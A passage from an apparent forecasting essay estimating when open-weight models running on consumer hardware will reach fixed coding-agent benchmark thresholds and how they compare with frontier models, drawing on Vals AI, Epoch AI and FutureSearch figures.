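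Verification training makes the largest difference, bringing both dates forward by about eight months. Student-conditioned distillation achieved the 31% with Qwen3.5-27B. It may achieve less with newer models because their developers could already be using similar methods.

The result also depends on the teacher. GLM-5.2 scored 79% in the study, only about 11 points above the estimate for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.5-27B closed about half the gap to its teacher. If Qwen3.8-27B did the same, it would reach about 73% and miss both thresholds. Kimi K3 is a stronger open-weight teacher and is already available. Vals AI measured 80.9% for Kimi K3 and 67.8% for GLM-5.2.

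Slower progress between generations has the next largest effect. The 12% figure is the reduction in failures from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first Qwen4 model released, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has a similar design with few active parameters, so this slower rate may be the relevant one. If each generation removed 12% of failures and took six months to arrive, local models would reach the repair threshold in early 2028 and the pass-reliability threshold in early 2029.

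The usual lag between frontier models and models that run on consumer hardware gives a separate estimate. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a repair rate of 75%, and Opus 4.8 followed in May with a pass reliability of 67%. With Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months for the lag, a local model would reach both levels by about May 2027. With solresol's figure of 14 to 28 months, it would reach them between summer 2027 and summer 2028.

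Local agents may lag frontier agents by longer than Epoch's figures suggest, so the base case is somewhat more believable than the earliest dates. The early end of the forecast range requires someone to apply verification training to a current local model and publish the results. The late end allows for small gains and slow releases. Pateder's extra 6 to 12 months for real use would be added to either end.

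### Last year's frontier and today's

The accuracy threshold is probably met for now, but it is harder to forecast because the target keeps changing. By Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.6-27B matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on version 2.0, and Qwen3.8-27B is better. Vals AI's list for version 2.1 includes neither Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.2, so there is no independent comparison with the best models of that time.

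The target will soon rise steeply. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from February 2026 scored 70.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on 1 October, scored 87.6%. The frontier failure rate therefore fell by more than half in about eight months. Starting from Vals AI's score of 58.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, the base case puts local models at about 73% in spring 2027 and 79% in late summer. They would pass the February 2026 frontier score a little over a year later, but would still be well short of Opus 5.5's score in October 2027.

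A local model could thus reach the fixed thresholds for repair and pass reliability, then fail the accuracy test a few months later because frontier models had improved faster. The gap would be more obvious on harder tasks. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

Matching the current frontier is much harder, even for large open-weight models. No open-weight model has ever held first place on a major overall leaderboard. FutureSearch (2026) estimates a 35% to 45% chance that one will at some point in 2027, but only a 13% chance that open-weight models will lead on at least a quarter of the days that year.

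Together these estimates imply that an open-weight model that reached first place would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting the longer requirement of 91 days, a quarter of the year. That seems reasonable, because the median lead has lasted only about seven weeks. An open-weight model would need an unusually long lead or several shorter ones, while closed laboratories kept releasing new models. A model that also has to fit on a gaming card has a much smaller chance of leading in 2027.
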